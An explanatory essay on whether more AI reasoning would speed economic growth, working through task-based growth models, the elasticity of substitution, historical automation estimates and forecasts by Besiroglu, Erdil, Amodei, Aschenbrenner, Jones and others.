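# Does More Machine Reasoning Speed Up Economic and Technological Growth, or Do Other Inputs Hold It Back?

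## The dispute and the economics needed to follow it

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. In the United States it has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that artificial intelligence could well break this pattern. AI systems reason better every few months, and people who study the subject disagree about what abundant reasoning of this kind would do. Reasoning here means solving problems that need only thought and information. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI and later the start-up Mechanize, thinks that more of it would not speed up growth very much by itself. He said in a 2025 conversation with his co-founder Ege Erdil and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the world is not "totally bottlenecked by not having enough good reasoning".

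Besiroglu argues that faster growth has four further conditions. Other industries must make complementary innovations, which are inventions that put the new technology to use. The whole economy must grow to support the development of all this technology, suppliers must upgrade the supply chains for materials and parts, and there must be demand for the products. In the case of the semiconductor, a physicist with the right idea still needed a supplier of germanium crystals, many people to help with the experiments, and a market large enough to pay back the fixed cost of trial and error. Besiroglu likens talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion.

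### Who expects what

Other forecasters expect reasoning to contribute much more to growth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, as the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he put the range at 10 to 20 per cent and rejected a figure of 300 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of growth of 30 per cent a year or more in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, and thought it quite possible that the economy would double several times a year. He expects AI systems to automate AI research first. Their much more capable successors would then solve robotics and speed up research in every field, and industry would expand as a result.

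Besiroglu and Erdil expect growth of about 30 per cent a year once AI can flexibly replace human workers, which is twice the top of the 10-to-15 range, so Besiroglu is not a sceptic about fast growth. Growth at roughly ten times the recent world rate, as this would be, is called explosive growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu judged it plausible but warned against high confidence, partly because regulators might intervene and partly because land, energy and capital accumulate slowly.

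They disagree with Aschenbrenner about how explosive growth would come about. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that machines that do ordinary jobs would add far more output than machines that only do research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development (R&D). The larger economy could then reinvest in equipment, and firms would become more productive as they learned by doing. Erdil told Patel that one has to "scale everything at once". The two men can therefore argue that bottlenecks would limit reasoning alone and still expect explosive growth from full automation, because labour and capital would then expand together.

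The camps disagree less than their headlines suggest, since all of them accept that reasoning needs other inputs. Aschenbrenner thinks the economists' model of bottlenecks is correct for the economy as a whole, but he expects AI research, one small part of it, to take off while people go on getting haircuts as usual. Amodei told Patel that trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after the capability, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. The camps differ on how quickly very capable reasoners could bring about the other inputs.

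They also differ over dates. Erdil guessed that software would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu guessed some five years earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) contrasts his own median of about 20 years with Amodei's view that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three. He places economists such as William Nordhaus, who allow for more than 100 years, at the far end. These estimates date from early 2025 and may already look slow. Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they still doubt that double-digit growth will follow soon. Besiroglu's point about the other conditions could therefore still hold even if the software arrived a decade before Erdil's date.

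Few of these people are disinterested. Mechanize exists to automate all work, Patel has invested in it, and Anthropic sells the reasoning.

### A bakery as a small economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. A bakery's bread counts toward GDP at the price customers pay. The flour used to make it isn't counted separately, because the price of the bread already covers it. GDP growth is the yearly rise in that total, corrected for inflation.

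The bakery can raise output by adding bakers (labour) or ovens (capital). Sometimes it bakes more without either, because the owner has found a better recipe or a better way to run the morning. Economists call this third source total factor productivity, or TFP. Nobody observes it directly; statisticians compute it as whatever growth remains once they have accounted for the rest:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.6 × labour growth)

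The weights are rough figures that Erdil quoted to Patel. Under these weights, if nothing else changes, 10 per cent more labour raises output by about 6 per cent, and 10 per cent more capital raises it by about 3 per cent. If the labour weight also held for large changes, doubling the workforce alone would raise output by only about 50 per cent.

The bakery now installs an AI system that forecasts sales and plans the shifts. Waste and idle time disappear, and output rises to 500 loaves, the most the oven can bake. The bakers and the oven are the same as before, so the whole increase counts as TFP growth. The owner then installs a system ten times as capable, but output stays at 500. The oven has become a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others raises output little.

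Planning and oven space are complements, meaning each becomes more useful when there is more of the other, so a second oven would make clever planning useful again. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes, since either can replace the other. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between these cases. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another, and much of the dispute is about its size.

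Believers in abundant reasoning could fairly reply that a more capable system might design a better oven for the bakery, but a manufacturer would still have to work out how to make it, and its suppliers would have to deliver the steel and parts. The town would also need enough money to finance the purchase and enough demand for the extra bread. These are Besiroglu's four conditions applied to a single bakery, and better reasoning helps with each of them without replacing any.

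### Three separate questions

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use evidence about one of three questions to answer another: how much one more unit of reasoning adds today, how fast output could grow, and how high it could eventually go. In the bakery, the next improvement in planning adds nothing, but sales could still grow quickly if ovens and customers arrived soon, and the eventual limit might be far above 500 loaves.

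Besiroglu's remark to Patel is about what reasoning adds today. The nearest thing to a measurement of this is the US growth data in Erdil and Barnett's essay. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. More capital per worker accounts for around half of that. TFP grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, and Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly half of this, or 0.4 percentage points, to private and public R&D. By that estimate, R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity.

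The figure supports Besiroglu, though less firmly than it first appears. Research requires laboratories and skilled manual work as well as reasoning, while better management, which the essay counts outside R&D, surely involves much reasoning. Erdil and Barnett concede that the data may understate R&D's contribution. An average over three decades also cannot show what would happen if one input grew a thousandfold while the others stayed fixed. Computing offers a partial precedent. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

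Aschenbrenner distinguishes a "growth effect", which raises the growth rate permanently, from a "level effect", which lifts output to a higher path, after which growth returns to its old rate. His example is a country that raises its science spending from 1 to 20 per cent of GDP. In the standard theory, growth eventually falls back, but the move to the higher path is large enough to speed up growth for decades. A limit on output therefore does not by itself rule out explosive growth in the 2030s.

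Erdil has a related complaint about economists. When he forecasts growth of 30 per cent a year, some of them ask how much more valuable a haircut or a restaurant meal could possibly become. They are objecting to the level output would eventually reach. But at 2 per cent a year output rises tenfold in about 116 years, and economists do not usually call that impossible. Anyone who accepts this has accepted that the economy can become ten times larger. The objection deserves an answer if critics restate it as one about time, asking how long builders, regulators and customers take to adapt.

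### From levels to rates

Moll and Imas recommend starting from levels. Ask how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then work out the yearly rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual growth rate is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

An economy must grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 per cent, a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, and by 16.6 per cent a year to become ten times as rich. Rearranging the formula gives how many times richer the economy would be if the growth rates in the headline forecasts lasted for 15 years.

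| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Years to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 35 | Long-run US trend |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 15 | Twice as rich in 15 years |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 7.3 | Amodei, lower figure |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 5.0 | Amodei, upper figure of the 10-to-15 range |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 4.5 | Ten times as rich in 15 years |
| 30% | 51 times | 2.6 | Aschenbrenner; also Besiroglu and Erdil |

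These rates assume that the acceleration begins immediately. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, output must grow by 6.1 per cent a year over the remaining ten to reach twice its starting level, and by almost 25 per cent a year to reach ten times that level.

Loose wording can also hide large differences between growth forecasts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. But the passage they quote doesn't specify how long a doubling takes. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15 per cent a year, the rate Amodei expects.

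Moll and Imas regard growth of 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely. They think double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, including R&D, continued spending by buyers and investors on what the machines produce, and no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. They note that even Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. They have also bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033, but that threshold is so far above their baseline that winning would be little evidence that 4 to 5 per cent was right.

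They decline to extend this claim to 2080 or 2100. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for American growth above 5 per cent as about 2055 to 2060, well after the period they discuss. He therefore doesn't obviously disagree with them, at least about the 2030s.

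## How one scarce task limits total output

Once the bakery's oven was full, better planning couldn't produce more bread, because nothing could replace oven space. In most businesses, one input can replace another at least a little. Better planning can help a baker stagger the batches and burn fewer loaves, which yields some extra bread from the same oven. Economists describe all these cases with one formula, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another.

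Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat an economy as a long list of tasks and combine the output of each, Y₁ to Yₙ, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The full formula also gives each task a weight. Economists call it a constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same however plentiful any task becomes. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. A task with unlimited output therefore adds nothing to the sum, and the remaining tasks limit total output to a finite amount.

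The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1 and the formula for two tasks becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If a larger bakery has planning and baking each at 1,000, it makes 500 loaves. Twice as much planning raises output to 667 loaves, ten times as much raises it to 909, and unlimited planning raises it to 1,000. Output is zero if either task is missing, however much there is of the other, so both tasks are essential, as is every task in an economy where σ is below one.

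If σ is one, each doubling of planning would raise output by the same percentage, so bread output could grow without limit as planning increased. Above one, the bakery could make bread without any baking. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches the hard limit of the first bakery.

### From a space shuttle to AI

The economist Michael Kremer published an early model of this kind in 1993 and named it after a rubber seal. The space shuttle Challenger launched in record cold in 1986, its O-rings turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by Timothy Taylor, retells the story to explain Jones's argument about AI. (Taylor is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article.)

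In Kremer's model, a firm makes its product in many steps, and the share of the product's full value that it can expect equals the success rates of all the steps multiplied together. With 20 steps and a 99 per cent success rate at each, the firm can expect 82 per cent of the full value. If the success rate at one step drops to 50 per cent, the firm can expect 41 per cent, and perfecting the other 19 steps raises that only to 50 per cent.

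Unlike Kremer's model, which concerns quality at a single moment, William Baumol's 1960s idea of "cost disease" concerns growth over time. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where output per hour has risen greatly, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, a rising share of spending goes to activities whose productivity improves slowly, and the growth rate of the whole economy gradually moves towards theirs.

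The constant-elasticity formula reproduces this limit. Suppose an economy has two tasks with equal shares of income and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Output of one task grows by 10 per cent a year and output of the other by 0.5 per cent. Total output at first grows by about 5.3 per cent a year. After 20 years the fast task earns only 14 per cent of income, and total growth has fallen to 1.8 per cent. After 50 years total growth is about 0.6 per cent, even though output of the fast task is still growing by 10 per cent a year.

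Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, automation gradually shifts tasks from people to machines, which has two opposite effects. The existing machines are spread over more tasks, leaving fewer for each, while workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and get more of them done. Bottlenecks may hold growth down even after machines have taken over most of the work, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research.

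Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later added machines that improve over time. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu showed that growth can stay steady as automation continues, because automation raises machines' share of income while improvements in the machines lower it. This is one explanation of how the United States could automate for 150 years and still grow at about 2 per cent.

### The gain from making some tasks free

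Suppose AI makes a set of tasks infinitely productive, and let s be those tasks' share of GDP today. We can calculate the gain in total output in three steps.

1. In competitive markets a task's share of GDP equals its share of the sum in the formula. The tasks that AI leaves alone therefore contribute (1 − s) × Y^ρ.
2. The infinitely productive tasks drop out of the sum. If nothing else changes, the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ.
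3. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ and dividing by Y gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, and to cognitive labour, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The last column below shows annual growth if the gain from cognitive labour is spread over 15 years and added to the usual 2 per cent a year.

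| σ | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | Annual growth over 15 years with free cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 10.6% |

The gains from infinite software are small at every value of σ in the table. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make Americans 2 per cent richer, which is the table's result for σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than half as large.

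For cognitive labour, the growth forecast depends on the value chosen for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0.5, growth would be close to the 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas expect, and at 0.75 it would reach Amodei's range. The gap widens as AI takes over more tasks. If AI made tasks worth 95 per cent of GDP free, output would rise 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3, 20-fold at 0.5 and 8,000-fold at 0.75. Jones often points out that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If each link earns an equal share of income, output would more than double at a σ of 0.3 and rise nearly sevenfold at 0.5, so calling the effects modest assumes a low σ.

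Calculations with slightly different assumptions can produce the same GDP gain. Taylor reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be 50 per cent of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The table shows the same gain for a third of GDP with σ at 0.3. For half of GDP, a 19 per cent gain requires a σ of about 0.2. With σ at 0.5, replacing that half would double output.

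The formula leaves out a large source of gain because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Free software would displace few people, but free cognitive labour would displace a third of the economy's paid inputs, and those people could move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, and were as productive as the people already there, output of those tasks would rise by half. The total gain at a σ of 0.3 would then be 78 per cent rather than 19, enough for growth of about 6 per cent a year over 15 years. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the outcome would probably fall between the two figures, and nearer the lower one in the early years.

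A recent survey suggests that this question is the main source of disagreement among experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### What automation has added since 1950

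Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. They assume that a firm can do any given task with people or with machines, and that it switches to machines when these become cheaper. At the moment of switching the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now benefits from machines that improve quickly. They write this as

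TFP growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from other sources, such as better products. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, and machines' share of income averaged 35 per cent.

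To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when firms had automated each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and compiles reports. For each sector, the tool listed essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated at ten-year intervals what fraction of each task machines performed. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

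Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises measured labour productivity. Jones and Tonetti subtract this effect from measured labour productivity growth of 2.3 per cent a year to get a baseline. The effect equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). At a σ of 0.3 it is 2.4 per cent a year, so the baseline is slightly below zero, and nearly all TFP growth must have come from machine productivity growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the baseline.

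They then consider what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42 per cent. Machines' improvement would then have affected only a tiny part of the economy, and by this calculation at least 87 per cent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later TFP growth in retail and in software, 57 per cent in motor vehicles and 20 per cent in computers.

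The estimate supports both sides of the dispute about AI. If it is right, making machines better at a fixed set of tasks soon stops adding much to output, as Besiroglu's remark about reasoning suggests. But moving machines into new tasks has driven most of the growth since 1950, and AI could speed that up.

The paper is labeled preliminary, with a note that its numbers may change. Balsinde (2026) put automation's share of past growth at "around half" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February. The economists' own checks for private business also gave widely varying results.

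| Assumption | Baseline growth per year (at most) | Machines' lead per year (at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 points | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 points | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 points | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | No figure given |

The result weakens but still holds at a σ of 0.1. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, the machines' lead almost disappears and, by the method's lower bound, automation accounts for only a few hundredths of a percentage point of the 1.2 per cent. The 87 per cent figure therefore depends even more on how ChatGPT dated the tasks than on σ. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate the error.

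The row for 0.5 implies that people's skill at their tasks, together with every other source of productivity, declined by at least 0.9 per cent a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or the measured automation rate is too high.

The method rests on two more assumptions. The first is that firms tend to automate the tasks in which human labour costs most. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The second is that machines would have improved just as fast in the frozen economy as in the real one. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this may not hold, since firms would have had less reason to build better machines if they couldn't use them for new tasks.

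### The evidence on σ

Historical accounting of this kind assumes a σ below one and cannot test that assumption. Most of the support for it comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many such studies and argue for a mean elasticity of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young estimates about 0.4 to 0.5.

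These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole, whereas σ measures substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower. A firm that finds labour expensive can hand some tasks to machines, so it can substitute machines for workers more easily than it can substitute one task for another. On that reasoning, the estimates are upper bounds on σ, and a value of 0.75 looks too high, at least for changes of the size these studies observed.

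Estimates of the elasticity of substitution leave room for a wide range of values. In a February draft, Jones and Tonetti assumed 0.5 and read Gechert's review as typical of a literature with median estimates around 0.5. A month later they assumed 0.3, based on the same review. A later version uses 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. Each value is defensible, but lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the gain from free cognitive labour from 50 per cent to 11 per cent.

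Computers provide more direct evidence. When a task becomes abundant, its share of income falls if σ is below one, because its price falls faster than its use grows, and rises if σ is above one. The share of US private-business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected if σ is below one.

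It is less clear that the fall in computers' share of income supports an elasticity (σ) as low as 0.3. Suppose, for illustration, that useful computing grew a hundredfold relative to output after 2000. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have dropped from 4.3 per cent to less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. A fall to 3.0 per cent corresponds to a σ of about 0.93. The low value can still be right if firms kept giving computers new tasks, since each new task raises the share. The task model would explain the share's rise in the 1990s in the same way. But then the elasticity that matters over several decades, which includes the discovery of new uses, is much higher than the one between fixed tasks.

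Jones's example from the labour market is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and that when AI helps with some of their tasks, the others become more valuable. The case fits the model, although an ageing population that needs more scans would also raise radiologists' pay.

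### Objections from people who expect faster growth

Critics doubt that an elasticity estimated from small changes can describe enormous ones. In the studies of capital and labour, wages and machine prices differ by modest amounts, while AI might multiply the supply of reasoning a thousandfold. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, asks whether the parameters that economists treat as "structural" would stay the same as AI advances. His examples concern how research effort and existing knowledge affect the flow of new ideas, but the same doubt applies to σ. Bayesian Investor adds that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much.

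Economists' best reply is that the supply of computing has multiplied by many millions while its share of income has fallen. Coey also concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he doesn't offer one. Still, the formula holds σ constant to keep the mathematics tractable, and no study has observed an economy with nearly free reasoning. The estimates come from economies close to today's, but the limit on output depends on how hard it is to replace the last scarce tasks once everything else is abundant. Substitution could be easier then (a higher σ) because firms would have stronger reasons to replace those tasks, or harder (a lower σ) because only irreplaceable tasks would be left.

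Another objection is that people may find ways around a scarce task. A bakery short of oven space, for example, could sell dough for customers to bake at home. Coey expects strong incentives to aim innovation at whichever tasks limit output, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together. Coey also suggests that AI may work alongside people on the scarce tasks. An electrician with an AI assistant might rewire a house faster, but the model assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines.

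Jones and Tonetti answer part of this in advance. They treat a redesign as a new procedure for an old task. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A new procedure raises productivity in the task without making the task less essential. This reasonably describes most redesigns, perhaps even the dough, since someone still has to bake it. But it does not answer Coey's point about the direction of innovation, which their own formula makes more pressing. Once AI has made the other tasks free, total output rises one for one with output of the tasks that remain. A procedure that doubled output in those tasks would double GDP, so firms would have a strong reason to look for one.

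Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and objects to the model's fixed list of tasks, which includes a long tail of jobs that resist automation. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode if machines took over every task, so they and the blogger disagree mainly about when that would happen. But σ would still matter for whatever stayed scarce, because the output gained from unlimited robot labour would depend on how easily it could replace the scarce inputs. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and Taylor points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

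The 2 per cent figure for software measures only what software earns from its present uses at present prices. If software cost nothing, people would also use it for things that aren't worth paying a programmer to do now. A small shop might commission its own stock-control system, and a school might have a different maths program written for each pupil. Neither Coey nor Bayesian Investor makes this argument, although the blog's complaint about a fixed list of tasks supports a similar conclusion.

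Economists can reply that the formula already covers many of these uses. If free software takes over work that people do today, then s is larger than 2 per cent, and the calculation for cognitive labour shows what happens when s reaches a third of GDP. New products are harder to fit into the formula. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are complements, adding an essential task could easily lower output, because it could hold back the rest. They also tried a version in which people value variety and inventors can create new goods. They say it delivered many of the same predictions, but they left it out for simplicity and recommend it for future research.

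The history of computing partly supports the critics on this point. If firms had found no new uses for computers after 2000, computing's share of income should have collapsed, but it fell by less than a third. Replacing the elasticity of 0.3 in the formula with the illustrative 0.93 raises the gain from free software from 0.9 per cent of GDP to about 30 per cent. This estimate is rough because it assumes a hundredfold rise in computing, and firms took more than two decades to find the new uses it reflects. But it is large enough to make 2 per cent a poor forecast of what AI that writes software will eventually add to GDP.

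## How reasoning becomes tested technology

The calculations so far treat AI as a cheaper way to do work that the economy already needs. AI could also invent things, and an invention can raise output in many places at once. Charles Jones explains why in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and income growth depends on how quickly researchers add to that stock.

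Economists summarise the process in an idea production function:

New ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers increases the flow of new ideas. If it is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. If it is 0.5, doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make new discoveries easier, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if new discoveries are harder because earlier researchers took the easy ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure the stock of ideas by the level of TFP.

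### More researchers, harder ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research effort in the United States with productivity growth since the 1930s. It measures effort as spending on R&D and other intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold while total factor productivity growth fell by a little under half, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

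"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found falling research productivity in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The number of new drugs per unit of research halved about every 20 years. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the listed companies in the paper's sample. But cotton research became more productive by one measure, as did cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

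Part of this decline comes from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count each improvement of a fixed percentage as one idea, so steps of constant size look like falling productivity. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But the definition can't explain the whole decline. If λ is one, the national data imply a φ of about −2, so even steps of constant size have become harder. For chips, by contrast, φ is about 0.8, which means that past progress helped with the next step, but not enough to sustain 35 per cent growth without more researchers.

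Companies may also be spending more of their R&D budgets on defending their markets. If so, the data would overstate how hard ideas have become to find, and a surge of AI research aimed at real problems could achieve more than past trends imply.

### Ten times the research effort

Suppose AI multiplies research effort tenfold overnight, after which effort goes on growing at its old rate of about 4 per cent a year. With λ at one and φ at −2, TFP growth would jump from 1.3 to 13 per cent a year. It would then fall quickly, because researchers would use up the easier ideas ten times as fast. In the long run the gain in TFP over its old path is

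Long-run gain = (increase in effort)^(λ/(1 − φ))

which for a tenfold increase is the cube root of ten, or 2.15. The table also works the example with λ at 0.5. The same history then implies a φ of −0.5.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth, λ = 1 | TFP above old path, λ = 1 | TFP growth, λ = 0.5 | TFP above old path, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 58% | 3.0% | 25% |
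| 20 | 2.2% | 81% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 106% | 1.8% | 78% |
| Eventually | 1.3% | 115% | 1.3% | 115% |

The long-run gain is the same in both cases because it depends on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. Historically, effort has grown about three times as fast as TFP, which puts that ratio at about a third whatever the value of λ. A higher λ makes the gain arrive sooner. Over the first decade, the jump adds about 4.6 percentage points a year to growth if λ is 1 and 2.2 points if it is 0.5. Either increase would be remarkable, but this is one of Aschenbrenner's level effects, so growth gradually returns to its original rate.

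A lasting acceleration requires research effort that keeps multiplying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate by Bloom and colleagues to model AI taking over research, with the number of AI researchers growing about fivefold every year. After a decade, effort would have multiplied almost ten million times and total factor productivity around 50 times, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Growth can therefore be explosive even if the returns to research diminish very steeply, provided that effort can grow that fast.

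The two sides disagree about that proviso. The data measure research effort as spending, which covers cell cultures, test rigs and trial patients as well as thought. An AI that increases only the thinking tenfold therefore increases total research effort by less than tenfold.

### Amodei's five limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asked what happens when only the amount of thinking increases. He suggested speaking of the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots won't help much.

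He names five things that can limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells divide at the same rate however intelligent the scientist studying them is. The second is data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but must wait for accelerators to test them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that no amount of thought can predict them far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, trial rules and reluctance to change. The fifth limit is the laws of physics.

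Amodei takes all these limits into account and still expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks many of the limits are strict in the short run but loosen later. For instance, researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required experiments on live animals. His estimate depends on how often such substitutes exist and how quickly researchers find them, and nobody has measured either.

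The need for data may be the hardest of the five to overcome by reasoning. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI is good at programming largely because the internet holds a huge record of people doing it, while for most other work there are only descriptions and advice. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and better algorithms cannot learn from data that don't exist. Some of the missing data, such as what customers will choose, will exist only once somebody puts a product on sale. Reed expects AI systems to become skilled at this other work at the rate people deploy them to do it.

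The argument is persuasive about business and politics but less so about natural science, where an AI system could design the experiment that produces the missing data. Running that experiment would still take time.

### Saturation and irreducible error

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, express the same worry in the constant-elasticity formula. They wanted a model in which both AI researchers and economists could state their beliefs as numbers. Their economy has a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely. In the main version the two are complements, so output approaches a ceiling if AI grows and physical production doesn't. They call this intelligence saturation. For example, AI could write excellent teaching materials, but a teacher would still have to deliver them in a classroom.

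Saturation follows from the assumption that σ is below one. Kording and Marinescu take their value from Oberfield and Raval's work on labour and capital, which is only indirect evidence here, as it was for tasks. They also cite research in which cognitive ability stops rising with income among the very highest earners. But a future AI system might differ from all people far more than they differ from one another, and pay is a poor measure of what a scientist contributes. The model is most useful for identifying where people disagree. If technology gradually turns physical tasks into virtual ones, as Amodei hopes it will with animal experiments, the two sectors become easier to substitute and the ceiling rises or disappears.

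Saturation assumes that reasoning could keep improving if there were enough physical capacity to use it. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith considers the more radical possibility that reasoning has a ceiling of its own. He quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains however clever the forecaster is. If a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, anyone who always calls heads will be right 60 per cent of the time, and a genius who knows nothing more about each toss can do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people are already close to this limit at forecasting events such as elections.

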